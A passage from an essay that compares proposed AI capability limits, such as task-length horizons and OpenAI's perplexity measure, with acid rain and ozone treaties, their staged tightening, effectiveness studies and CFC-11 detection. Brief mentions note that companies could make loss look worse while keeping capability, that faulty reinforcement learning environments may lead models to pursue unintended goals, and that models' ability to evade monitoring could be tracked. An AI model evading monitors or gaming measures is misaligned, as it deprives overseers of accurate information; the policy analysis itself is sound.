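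Task length can be measured in hours, a unit that anyone can understand and a treaty clause could use. METR, a non-profit testing group, times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. Task length is also more closely connected to harm than most measures are, since an agent that can work alone for a week can do things that one limited to ten minutes cannot.

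Longer tasks are harder to use, however. To establish that a task takes forty hours, METR has to find several experts and pay each of them for a week, and it needs many such tasks to get a stable result. The group's researchers acknowledge in the full title of their November update that measurement is getting harder (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The 50 percent success rate is also an arbitrary standard. A burglar may be happy with a tool that works one time in ten, while a hospital would not accept one that fails one time in a hundred.

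Epoch notes that METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40% from October 2024. This supports the finding less than it seems, because both groups test the same models, mostly on tasks that a computer can mark easily, and developers train heavily on tasks of that kind.

### OpenAI's proposal to count by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a different unit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed that companies compare how well their models predict unseen text. In his view, most techniques in modern AI draw on the intelligence a model acquires in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict a huge collection of text and other data.

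A model reads a passage one piece at a time and gives each possible next piece a probability. The loss is the average surprise at what actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × Σₙ ln pₙ

perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of pieces and pₙ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came at position n. Lower loss and perplexity are better. If the probabilities for three pieces were ½, ¼ and ½, the loss would be 0.92 and the perplexity 2.5, meaning that on average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among two and a half equally likely options.

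Pachocki published the results for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

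Pachocki wanted companies to adopt common limits based on this measure and others. A company would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea eight days later. They called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" and argued that without shared rules cautious companies would fall behind. They did not suggest a number for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

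Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute because it measures the result of training. A company that learns to train more efficiently reaches a perplexity limit sooner, whereas under a compute threshold it could train a more capable model before reaching the limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes a METR employee who made this point in a personal comment.

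Mowshowitz supports publishing the figures but sees two problems. Perplexity leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, and companies that use different data, or split text into pieces differently, will get different scores for reasons unrelated to ability. On OpenAI's own chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the chart's recent steep fall may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small.

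The link to harm is also weak. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Researchers can forecast a model's loss quite well from the size of the training run, but they cannot use the loss to predict how many power stations the model could help someone attack.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but said it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

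The first is that loss does not register reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives the comparison he made between OpenAI's own models, using a composite ability score that Anthropic calculates:

| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
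| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly the same loss, and the 22-point gap between them came largely from reinforcement learning.

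The second drawback is that a company could easily cheat. Kaplan thinks it could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as good. For instance, it might leave some of the learning until a later stage that nobody measures. CFC producers could not cheat this way, because a factory could not make its CFC-12 weigh less.

The third drawback is that companies barred from improving pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan believes carries a greater risk that models will pursue things their developers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice settings in which models earn rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The ozone treaty would have had the same problem if it had limited only CFC-11, since foam makers would have switched to chemicals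 it left out.

This is a strong objection to a limit on loss alone, but neither company proposed one, and Pachocki had mentioned "other measurements" from the start. Comparing the companies is a more immediate obstacle. Each measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

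EMEP's chemists dealt with a similar problem by sending every laboratory the same sample. A neutral body could hold a secret collection of text and have each company's raw model predict it. The score would be per character, so it would not matter how each company splits up text. This would make the numbers comparable, but it would not prevent the cheating Kaplan describes, and companies would have to let someone test models they have never released.

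Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He could build on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, which gives the company's own figures for the share of AI research that AI does, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures.

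If governments used several measures of AI ability, they would have to decide how to combine them. The negotiators of the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, which limited four pollutants at once, had some idea of how to compare them because chemists could calculate how much acid came from each. Hordijk and Amann put the shares in Europe at about 60% from sulphur and 20% each from nitrogen oxides and ammonia. For AI, nobody knows how much extra skill at evading monitors is as bad as a given improvement in writing software. Until someone does, separate limits on each measure would be safer than a weighted total, because a company could not then offset a high score on a dangerous ability with a low score on a harmless one.

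Altman and Brockman's suggestion for the first limit comes closest to a critical load. They want it to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, so it would be set by how much the overseers can handle. A lake's critical load stays much the same during negotiations, but the AI equivalent changes whenever a company improves its monitoring or trains a model that is better at evading it. Someone would have to estimate it again for every new model.

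## Commitments that tighten in stages

Once governments could count pollution in an agreed unit, they could write limits and later make them stricter. Both treaty families started with weak commitments. The Air Convention contained no limits, and the Montreal Protocol at first required countries only to halve their use of CFCs. Governments then tightened the rules over several decades. On acid rain they negotiated a new treaty almost every time, while on ozone they could often change the numbers in the existing treaty.

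### Acid rain, one protocol at a time

Britain and West Germany, both large polluters, opposed any sulphur target when diplomats drafted the Air Convention. Byrne (2015) explains in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* that the other negotiators accepted a loose text to keep such countries in. Members promised to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and to reduce it gradually, "as far as possible", but set no numbers, deadlines or penalties. They also agreed to share research, consult one another and keep EMEP running, and from 1983 their representatives met every year.

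Those meetings produced the protocols. The dates in the table come from *Working together to reduce airborne pollution*, a guide by Sweden's environmental protection agency. Most of the absences come from Isaksen's *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* (2018), which lists the countries that ratified each protocol, or formally approved it at home.

| Signed | In force | What members promised | Some who stayed out |
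|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1987 | Cut sulphur dioxide by 30% from its 1980 level by 1993 | United Kingdom, Poland, Spain, United States |
| 1988 | 1991 | Hold nitrogen oxides at their 1987 level from the end of 1994 | Portugal, Romania, Turkey |
| 1991 | 1997 | Cut volatile organic compounds (vapours from petrol and solvents that help form smog), usually by 30% by 1999 | Canada, United States |
| 1994 | 1998 | Keep sulphur dioxide under a separate ceiling for each country | Portugal, Turkey, United States |
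| 1999 | 2005 | Keep four pollutants under national ceilings by 2010 | Russia, Turkey |
| 2012 (amendment) | 2019 | Meet national percentage cuts by 2020, now including fine particles | Russia, Turkey |

The 30% figure of 1985 was a political compromise, and some governments had already formed a "30% club" to promote it. In 1984 Britain's environment department argued for joining, but the state electricity company objected that the science was too uncertain, and won. Wettestad (1996) notes in *Acid Lessons?* that Britain, Poland and Spain, the largest polluters to refuse, had produced about 23% of Europe's sulphur emissions in 1980. The European Community as a body never joined either, because it lacked the necessary support from its members.

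Nitrogen oxides were harder to cut than sulphur. *A Tale of Two Collectives*, a 1994 working paper by Murdoch and Sandler, points out that power stations, which governments could control fairly easily, emitted 47% of the sulphur in 1980. Vehicles, with millions of owners, emitted 54% of the nitrogen oxides. Governments therefore agreed only to freeze nitrogen oxide emissions, and the United States used 1978 as its baseline instead of 1987. Twelve European governments wanted more and signed a declaration outside the treaty to cut emissions by 30% by 1998.

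The 1991 protocol on volatile organic compounds let countries choose among several commitments. Most chose a 30% cut, measured from a year they picked themselves, which ranged from 1984 for Switzerland to 1990 for Italy. Norway and Canada promised the cut only in certain areas, along with a national freeze, while Bulgaria, Greece and Hungary promised only a freeze. In the 1994 and 1999 protocols, governments replaced most of this bargaining with targets that modellers had calculated from critical loads and costs. A uniform cut had not been enough. According to Wettestad, the area of Norway receiving more sulphur than nature could handle kept growing while European emissions fell by about 40%, and in 1995 it exceeded 110,000 square kilometres.

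In December 2023, governments decided to revise the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol for a second time. *Revision of the Gothenburg Protocol* (Spranger, 2026), a presentation by the chair of the working group on strategies, lists eight issues, including whether to cover methane and how to make it easier for other countries to join. In December 2025 the members paused preparations for new national cuts so that governments could check the emission forecasts modellers had made for them. They meet again on 7 December 2026. The EU has supported moving the end of the talks to 2028, and *Updates from the Convention* (Ruyssenaars, 2026), by EMEP's chair, gives December 2028 as a possible date. If the new version is adopted then and takes as long to come into force as the 2012 amendment did, it will not bind any country until 2035.

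Part of the difficulty is that the protocol has grown so detailed. Its technical annexes contain long lists of emission limits for particular kinds of factory, vehicle and farm. In its statements to the May 2026 session, the EU calls the number of requirements one of the main barriers to ratification (Council of the European Union, *Convention on Long Range Transboundary Air Pollution (CLRTAP)*, 2026). It suggests a shorter list covering only the most important sources, interim targets for countries with poor emission data, and regular national plans. It doubts that every country outside the protocol could require new cars to meet Euro 6c, a recent European exhaust standard, but insists that no limit on the main sources should be weaker than today's. This offer might persuade governments that stayed out because of the paperwork, but probably not those that stayed out because of the cost.

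### Ozone, and the power to adjust

The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits either. Two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the day they adopted it in September 1987. It would take effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, so that a few small states could not bring it into force alone. It met both conditions and took effect in January 1989.

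The members then tightened it at a speed that the acid rain negotiators never matched. The table shows the limits on the main CFCs for industrial countries, and the chemicals that each round of talks added:

| Year of decision | Limit on CFCs | Chemicals added |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Freeze from 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998 | Five CFCs and three halons |
| 1990 | 50% cut from 1995, 85% from 1997, none after 1999 | More CFCs and two solvents |
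| 1992 | 75% cut from 1994, none after 1995 | HCFCs and methyl bromide |
| 2016 | (Already at zero) | HFCs |

The members used a different legal procedure for each column. A change to the limit on a chemical the treaty already covers is called an adjustment. A government proposes one at least six months before the yearly meeting, and members try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds vote. The United Nations then notifies every government, and six months later the new limit binds all members, including any that opposed it, without another vote in any parliament.

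Adding a new chemical or a new kind of duty requires an amendment. Members adopt it at the same meeting, but it takes effect only after enough of them have ratified it, and then only for those that have. In London in June 1990, delegates used both procedures. They set the earlier end date for CFCs through an adjustment, which took effect in March 1991. They limited two solvents through an amendment, which took effect in August 1992.

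It is remarkable that sovereign states accept adjustments, because they agree in advance to obey limits they have not seen. Several features made this tolerable. Members could change only the numbers for chemicals the treaty already covered, and only after the expert panels had reported. A government that could not accept a new limit could leave the treaty with a year's notice once it had been bound for four years. In practice, members have adopted adjustments by consensus.

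China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after the other members had agreed on funding. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 covers HFCs, which many companies had adopted in place of CFCs. HFCs contain no chlorine and do almost no harm to ozone, but many of them warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Industrial countries agreed to cut them by 85% by 2036, and most developing countries by 80% by 2045. The treaty had not covered HFCs, so adding them required an amendment, which took effect in 2019.

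Industrial countries agreed to stop making halons from 1994. In 2026, delegates were still discussing halon 1301 in civil aircraft, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations.

The Air Convention's members never gave themselves a comparable power over national emission cuts. Each tightening needs fresh ratification, which has sometimes taken many years. A 2009 revision to the protocol on persistent organic pollutants, long-lasting poisons that include several pesticides, took effect in 2022. Neighbouring countries can also be subject to different versions of the rules.

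### Did the protocols cut emissions?

Wettestad reports that all 21 countries in the 1985 protocol met the 30% target and together cut sulphur by about 48%. This doesn't show that the protocol caused the cuts. Ten countries had already passed the target in the year they signed, according to Forster's (2010) *Common versus Differentiated Goals in the Face of Between-Country Inequities*, a student paper that draws on earlier legal research. Britain refused to sign but still cut its emissions by 37%.

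Countries burn less coal for many reasons besides treaties, including recessions, the switch to gas and nuclear power, and voters' demand for cleaner air in their own cities. To judge a treaty, researchers therefore have to estimate what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual. Most of the disagreement in this literature is about how to make that estimate.

In 1993 the political scientist Marc Levy reviewed the evidence country by country and sorted governments by how the treaty had influenced them. He called the mechanism "tote-board diplomacy", after the board at a racecourse that displays the running totals. Governments announced their pledges and reported their emissions in front of one another, and anyone could see who was behind. Levy thought the rules were weak, but he argued that they increased the pressure on reluctant governments, kept the subject on ministers'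 agendas and gave campaigners at home something to cite.

Wettestad was less persuaded. He studied Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway closely and concluded that neither the convention nor the protocol seemed to explain much of their emission cuts. Many of the cuts came before 1985, and he thought most of the later ones probably had nothing to do with international rules. He did not reject Levy's mechanism, but said researchers still had to substantiate it. That is a fair criticism, since it is hard to tell from emission figures whether embarrassment led a government to make cuts.

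The economists Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent (1997) modelled 25 European countries in *A Tale of Two Collectives*. Their method, set out in an earlier working paper, divides each country's cut into a mandatory part, up to 30% of 1980 emissions, and a voluntary part beyond that. A country that emitted 1,000 tonnes in 1980 and now emits 600 has made a mandatory cut of 300 tonnes and a voluntary cut of 100. Murdoch and Sandler then tested whether income, how much of a country's sulphur fell on its own land, and how much its neighbours had cut explained the voluntary part.

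They found that countries in the sulphur protocol partially free rode, making smaller voluntary cuts when their neighbours made larger ones. Free riding was stronger for nitrogen oxides, which travel farther, so a country gets less of the benefit of its own cuts. Isaksen objects that the researchers included only countries covered by the protocols, so they could not show what would have happened without a treaty.

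Finus and Tjotta (2003), in *The Oslo protocol on sulfur reduction*, asked whether the 1994 ceilings demanded more than governments would have done out of self-interest. Suppose that, for the invented countries A, B and C from the earlier examples, each tonne of sulphur does €1,000 of damage wherever it lands. A receives 30% of its own sulphur, so out of self-interest it would pay up to €300 to remove a tonne. That tonne also does €250 of damage in B and C combined, so removing it is worth €550 to the three countries together. A treaty achieves something only if it gets A to spend more than €300 per tonne.

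Finus and Tjotta calculated that Europe's 1994 targets were close to a Nash equilibrium, the outcome when each country does only what suits itself, given what the others are doing. They also found that free riding would have undermined tougher targets, so they didn't blame the negotiators. These results depend on very uncertain estimates of what acid rain damage costs each country. Negotiators had turned to critical loads partly to avoid putting a price on that damage.

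Helm and Sprinz (1999) proposed a way to score such treaties:

score = (actual cut − cut without a treaty) ÷ (best joint cut − cut without a treaty)

A score of 0 means that the treaty added nothing, and 1 means that it achieved everything cooperation could. The actual sulphur cut was 48%. If the best joint cut was 70% and countries would have cut 30% without the treaty, the score is 18 ÷ 40 = 0.45. If they would have cut 45% without it, the score is 3 ÷ 25 = 0.12. Nobody can observe what countries would have cut without the treaty, yet a moderate change in that number makes the treaty look either fairly successful or nearly useless.

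### Why the statistical studies disagree

Other researchers tried to estimate what would have happened without a treaty by looking at countries that stayed out. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, paid particular attention to self-selection, the problem that governments choose whether to join and those already cutting emissions are the most likely to do so. The economists Aakvik and Tjøtta published two versions of the same project, both titled *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?* (2007, 2011), with opposite conclusions. Isaksen's later study used global data.

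| Study | Countries and years | How it estimates the counterfactual | Effect of the 1985 sulphur protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ringquist and Kostadinova | 19 European, 1980–1994 | Countries that stayed out, with a correction for self-selection | None discernible |
| Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2007 | 30 European, 1960–2002 | Countries that stayed out, allowing each country its own steady trend | About 3% a year |
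| Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2011 | 30 European, 1960–2002 | As in 2007, but each country's trend can bend | None significant |
| Isaksen | Worldwide data, 1970–2008 | A weighted mix of countries outside the protocol | 22% lower emissions after ten years |

The two papers by Aakvik and Tjøtta show how much a protocol's estimated effect depends on the trend assumed for emissions. For example, a country's emissions might fall from 100 to 80 in the five years before it joins a protocol and from 80 to 60 in the five years after, while a neighbour that stays out remains at 100. The country's average falls from 90 to 70, so the protocol appears to have cut emissions by 20. A statistician who assumes that emissions would have kept falling at the old rate finds no effect. If the model lets the trend curve, it can explain even more of the fall without the treaty.

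Allowing for existing trends in emissions avoids crediting a treaty with cuts that would have happened without it. But it understates the treaty's effect if governments made early cuts because they expected a treaty. Sulphur was the Air Convention's main concern from 1979, and the 1985 protocol measured cuts against 1980 levels, so a government that expected a protocol had good reason to start early.

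Isaksen, an economist then at the London School of Economics, therefore measured the protocol's effects from 1980. For each country in the protocol, she built a synthetic twin, a weighted average of countries outside it. A computer chose the weights so that the twin's emissions before 1980 matched the real country's as closely as possible. She drew on countries far from Europe, because a neighbour might copy a member's policies or technology and so make the treaty look less effective. She also left out Germany, Poland and other countries that the collapse of communism had disrupted.

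Members' sulphur emissions were 23% below those of their twins after five years and 22% below after ten, so the whole gap opened in the first five years. After ten years, emissions of nitrogen oxides were 18% lower and those of volatile organic compounds were 20% lower. When Isaksen moved the start to 1987, the year the sulphur protocol took effect, the effect became small and insignificant. She also reran the 2011 approach on her own data. The choice of start date and comparison countries explained some of the difference in results, but allowing for trends explained most of it.

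Starting in 1980 solves one problem but creates another, because a synthetic twin matches a country's past emissions and doesn't account for plans the country had already made. France, for example, decided in 1974 to build dozens of nuclear reactors, and most of them began producing electricity in the 1980s. French sulphur emissions would have fallen sharply in that decade even without the Air Convention, and no mixture of other countries' emissions before 1980 could have predicted the drop. Isaksen acknowledges another possible explanation for her results, that countries with falling emissions were more inclined to ratify. Her emission figures are also estimates, which the compilers of the database calculated from activities such as fuel use and from assumptions about how much each activity pollutes.

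The results conflict less than they seem to. Most of the studies that find no effect test whether emissions fell faster after the 1985 protocol, which probably did not happen. Isaksen looks at what happened to the countries in the process from the start and finds a substantial gap, some of which is due to energy policy. Signing the protocol seems mostly to have recorded cuts already under way. The wider process of measuring, meeting and expecting a deal probably brought some of those cuts forward, though by much less than the full 22%.

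The evidence that the nitrogen freeze worked is clearer, even though it required less. *Do voluntary international environmental agreements work?* (Bratberg, Tjøtta and Øines, 2003) found that emissions in member countries fell about 2.4 percentage points a year faster than they otherwise would have. Fewer of these cuts would have happened without the agreement, since traffic was growing and nuclear power could not reduce emissions from cars.

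Economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler made a similar charge against the first ozone limits, arguing in a 1997 article on CFCs that the Montreal Protocol of 1987 largely formalized cuts that countries were willing to make on their own. Their explanation is plausible for a 50% cut, part of which companies could achieve by giving up CFCs in spray cans. It is much weaker for the complete phase-out that followed, which reached uses such as refrigeration, where companies had insisted for years that they had no substitute.

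### Framework conventions and dated promises for AI

The framework conventions that lawyers and researchers have proposed for AI, such as the one Cass-Beggs and colleagues have sketched, would begin without binding limits, as the Air Convention did. A reluctant government could join without committing to much, and its officials would then sit through the scientific discussions every year, as the British did. But the Air Convention went six years without a limit, and a framework convention could also never adopt one, while governments cite their membership as proof that they are doing something.

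The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI provides for regular meetings of its members, at which governments could draft protocols. But it sets no limits on what developers may build, exempts activities that protect national security, and lets each member choose how to deal with private companies. It also has no counterpart to EMEP, whose continuing joint measurements helped weaken the British government's doubts about acid rain.

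The White House, by contrast, has started with deadlines and no treaty. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for all AI) is a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord's first deadline falls three months after the signing, whereas the Air Convention's first deadline for a cut came fourteen years after governments signed it.

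The accord is quicker than the treaties because it involves one government and a few companies, needs no parliament's approval, and covers how companies organise themselves rather than how capable their models may become. The same features make it easy to abandon. The 1988 nitrogen declaration is a mild warning. By the mid-1990s most countries in the binding freeze were meeting it, but only Austria, Denmark and Switzerland seemed reasonably on course for the declaration's voluntary 30% cut. Wettestad wondered whether the declaration's weaker legal status was to blame, though its target was also much harder.

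The acid rain studies suggest asking whether the accord requires companies to do anything they weren't already doing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have employed safety researchers for years, so the deadline for safety teams may require as little of them as the 1985 protocol required of the ten countries that had already met it. Hiring auditors may be a bigger change. Judging later whether the accord worked will require a record of what each company did beforehand, preferably from before the talks began, since companies may have acted early in expectation of a deal. The record would also make it possible to show the six companies' progress side by side on a tote board.

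On 21 September, eight days before the accord, leaders issued a call on the control of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. The call creates no duties, but in practice neither did the Air Convention's promise to "endeavour". That promise gained some force because the parties had to meet every year to consider new data.

### Who would decide on the next stage?

An AI agreement that tightens in stages needs something to trigger each stage. The Montreal Protocol requires a review at least every four years. Events have sometimes triggered tighter commitments, as when West Germans came to believe that their forests were dying. But governments cannot plan for such events, and for AI the equivalent might be the disaster that the agreement was meant to prevent. OpenAI has suggested limits that companies may pass only with adequate safeguards. Measured capability would then be the trigger,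 but companies do not yet agree on how to measure it.

Whatever triggers a tightening, someone must have the authority to act on it. Under the original Montreal rule, an adjustment needed a two-thirds majority that also represented at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals. An AI agreement could use computing power in place of consumption. The UN panel cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of that power, which would let it block any adjustment. China could be outvoted and would presumably refuse to join on those terms.

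In 1990 the ozone treaty's members changed the voting rule so that an adjustment needed a majority of the industrial countries and a majority of the developing ones. If an AI agreement with a similar rule put the countries with leading developers in their own group, and that group were just the United States and China, each would have a veto. Both might find that acceptable, but the rules could then tighten only when both governments wanted it, and adjustments would lose much of their advantage over ordinary negotiation.

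Adjustments would also cover less for AI. They work for ozone because the list of harmful chemicals changes slowly, and members need an amendment only to add something like HFCs. New AI abilities appear all the time, and often nobody has listed them. An agreement that named particular dangers would need constant amendments. Broad categories would let governments tighten limits quickly, but each government would give the others far more power over its industry than it ever did with CFC-12. Governments that distrust one another will probably insist on naming particular dangers.

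Even the fast procedure may be too slow. The quickest acid rain protocol, signed in 1985, took 26 months to come into force. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, that length would grow between 13-fold and 90-fold in that time. The ozone adjustment of June 1990 took a little over eight months, not counting the time spent preparing the proposal, and task length would still grow two- to fourfold over that period.

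A partial answer is to write the later stages into the first agreement. The 1987 protocol set dates for a freeze, a 20% cut and a 50% cut, so members could move from one to the next without another meeting. For AI, governments could attach duties to test results instead of dates. For example, a developer whose model reached an agreed level of skill at finding software flaws would have to let outside experts examine its security before using the model any further. Governments would still have to argue about the levels, but they could do it once, before any company had a finished model to defend.

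Delay also does more harm with AI than with CFCs. In 1992, when the ozone treaty's members moved up the date for ending CFC production, the CFCs already in the air went on destroying ozone, but they were slowly breaking down, and every tonne that factories did not make still helped. Nobody can recall published model weights, so a limit adopted after a developer has released a model that exceeds it can restrain only later models.

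## Checking national reports against independent measurement

Members of the acid rain and ozone treaties have to show each other that they are keeping to their limits. They do this mainly by reporting their own figures, so a government can leave out what it wants to hide. For ozone, the other members turned out to have a check that no single government controlled, because chemists can measure a banned gas in air collected thousands of kilometres from the factory that made it.

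### Yearly reports and the Implementation Committee

Under Article 7 of the Montreal Protocol, each government has nine months after the end of each year to report how much of each controlled chemical its companies made, imported, exported, destroyed or used up as raw material. Officials take the figures from factories and customs records. The Ozone Secretariat converts the tonnes into weighted totals and compares them with the limits. It can also compare countries' reports with one another, since one country's exports should appear in another's imports.

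When a total is too high or a report is missing, the case goes to the Implementation Committee. Ten governments sit on it, two from each of five regions. Governments may accuse one another, but hardly any have. Most cases begin when the Secretariat notices a discrepancy or a government reports itself. The committee asks for an explanation and usually negotiates a plan with yearly targets. The Meeting of the Parties can then offer money and advice, issue a caution, or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including the right to trade in the controlled chemicals.

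The procedure had its hardest test in 1995. Industrial countries had to stop making CFCs by the end of that year, and in May a group of Eastern European governments, including Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, said they would have trouble meeting the deadline. The Soviet Union had broken up four years earlier, leaving chemical plants in one new country and their customers in another, and nobody had the money to convert the factories. Russia wanted several more years. The committee treated the announcement as a report of non-compliance, so Russia entered the procedure without anyone having to accuse it.

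In December the members in effect let Russia finish late, on the condition that it supply detailed data and export CFCs only to other former Soviet republics. The Russian delegation objected to the trade restriction, but the members adopted the decision anyway. Russia still had a strong reason to cooperate because international funding for converting its factories depended on the committee's approval. Donor governments later paid, through the World Bank, to close the Russian CFC plants, and production ended in December 2000, almost five years after the deadline.

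The outcome was good for a country in that much trouble, but everyone agreed on the facts from the start. Russia had admitted the problem and needed the money. Even so, the official figures left out the Russian CFCs that smugglers shipped to Western Europe and the United States in the mid-1990s, often with papers describing new gas as recycled.

The Air Convention has a similar committee, which governments created in the 1994 sulphur protocol and later put in charge of all the protocols. It checks whether countries have submitted emission figures and whether those figures meet their pledges. The convention has no fund and cannot restrict trade, so its governing body can do little except ask for a timetable and then repeat the request more firmly. Spain exceeded its nitrogen limit for years while receiving such requests. The figures are also estimates, which officials calculate from fuel use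 and typical emission rates. EMEP's stations can show that a region's reported emissions look wrong, but pollution from neighbouring countries mixes, so the stations provide a fairly weak check on any one country.

### The gas that did not fall fast enough

CFC-11 was used mainly to make insulating foam. Every government had agreed to end production by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. The gas was still leaking from old foam and refrigerators, which researchers call banks, but the banks were not growing, so its concentration in the air should have kept falling at least as fast as before.

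*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) showed that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, then only about half as fast. The team, mostly from NOAA, measures air from remote sites where no nearby factory can distort the result.

A short calculation turns that slowdown into tonnes:

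emissions = change in the atmospheric stock + (stock ÷ lifetime)

The stock is the total weight of the gas in the atmosphere. The lifetime is how long an average molecule survives, so stock ÷ lifetime is the amount that sunlight destroys each year. If nobody released any CFC-11, the stock would shrink by exactly that amount. If it shrinks by less, new gas must have made up the difference. With round figures close to the real ones, and a lifetime of 57 years, the sum looks like this:

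| Tonnes | Average year, 2002–2012 | Average year, 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 5,700,000 | 5,300,000 |
| Destroyed in the year | 100,000 | 93,000 |
| Change in the stock | −47,000 | −26,000 |
| Emissions | 53,000 | 67,000 |

Emissions had therefore risen by about 14,000 tonnes a year when they should have been falling slowly. Montzka and colleagues estimated the rise at 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000.

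Nobody knows the lifetime exactly. Montzka told the Associated Press (2018) that nature removes about 2% of the gas each year, which implies a lifetime of 50 years. With that figure in the table, emissions come to 67,000 tonnes in the first period and 80,000 in the second. Both numbers are much higher than before, but the rise of 13,000 tonnes is almost the same as before. The calculation is therefore much better at revealing a change in emissions than at measuring their size. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* adds that uncertainty about how fast old equipment leaks has also made it hard to say how much of the total is illegal.

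A change in the winds could also explain part of the slowdown, because winds affect how quickly CFC-11 reaches the altitude where sunlight destroys it. Montzka's group ran detailed models of the atmosphere and found that the true rise in emissions might be as little as half their estimate. Two other findings persuaded them that the rise was real. The gap in CFC-11 levels between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by 50%, which suggested a new source in the north, since air takes about a year to mix between the hemispheres. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to arrive together with other industrial chemicals, in air that seemed to come from eastern Asia. The team concluded that someone was probably making the gas again.

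### Finding the factories

Investigators on the ground found the source of the CFC-11 emissions before atmospheric scientists did. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had told its staff they used CFC-11 to make foam. CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternative, HCFC-141b, whose supply the treaty had begun to limit, and some sellers said it made better foam. The New York Times had published similar findings a few weeks earlier.

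A handful of interviews could not establish how much gas was involved, so scientists turned to two stations downwind of China, at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Instruments there sample the air many times a day and record a spike whenever a plume of pollution passes over. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, found that the spikes had grown after 2012. They combined the measurements with weather records in computer models of how plumes travel, and worked out which emissions on the ground would best explain the readings.

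Rigby and his colleagues estimated that eastern China emitted 7,000 (±3,000) more tonnes of the banned chemical CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Dialogue Earth reports that most of the increase came from Shandong and Hebei provinces and the area around them. In Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, Rigby said that stations outside Asia had recorded signals consistent with falling emissions in their own regions.

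Rigby's team could not tell which industry was responsible, as the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* acknowledges. The campaigners had found the industry but could not measure its emissions. A Chinese official could have dismissed the interviews as gossip or the models as guesswork, but it would have been hard to dismiss both.

The Chinese government started a nationwide inspection campaign in 2018, closed some illegal plants, and promised better laboratories and its own air monitoring. Inspectors visited more than a thousand companies but reported few violations, which made the thousands of tonnes of unexplained emissions hard to account for. China's official reports had shown it in compliance throughout, and the treaty's members never made a formal finding against it. They asked the scientific and technology panels to investigate and discussed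 the results at their meetings.

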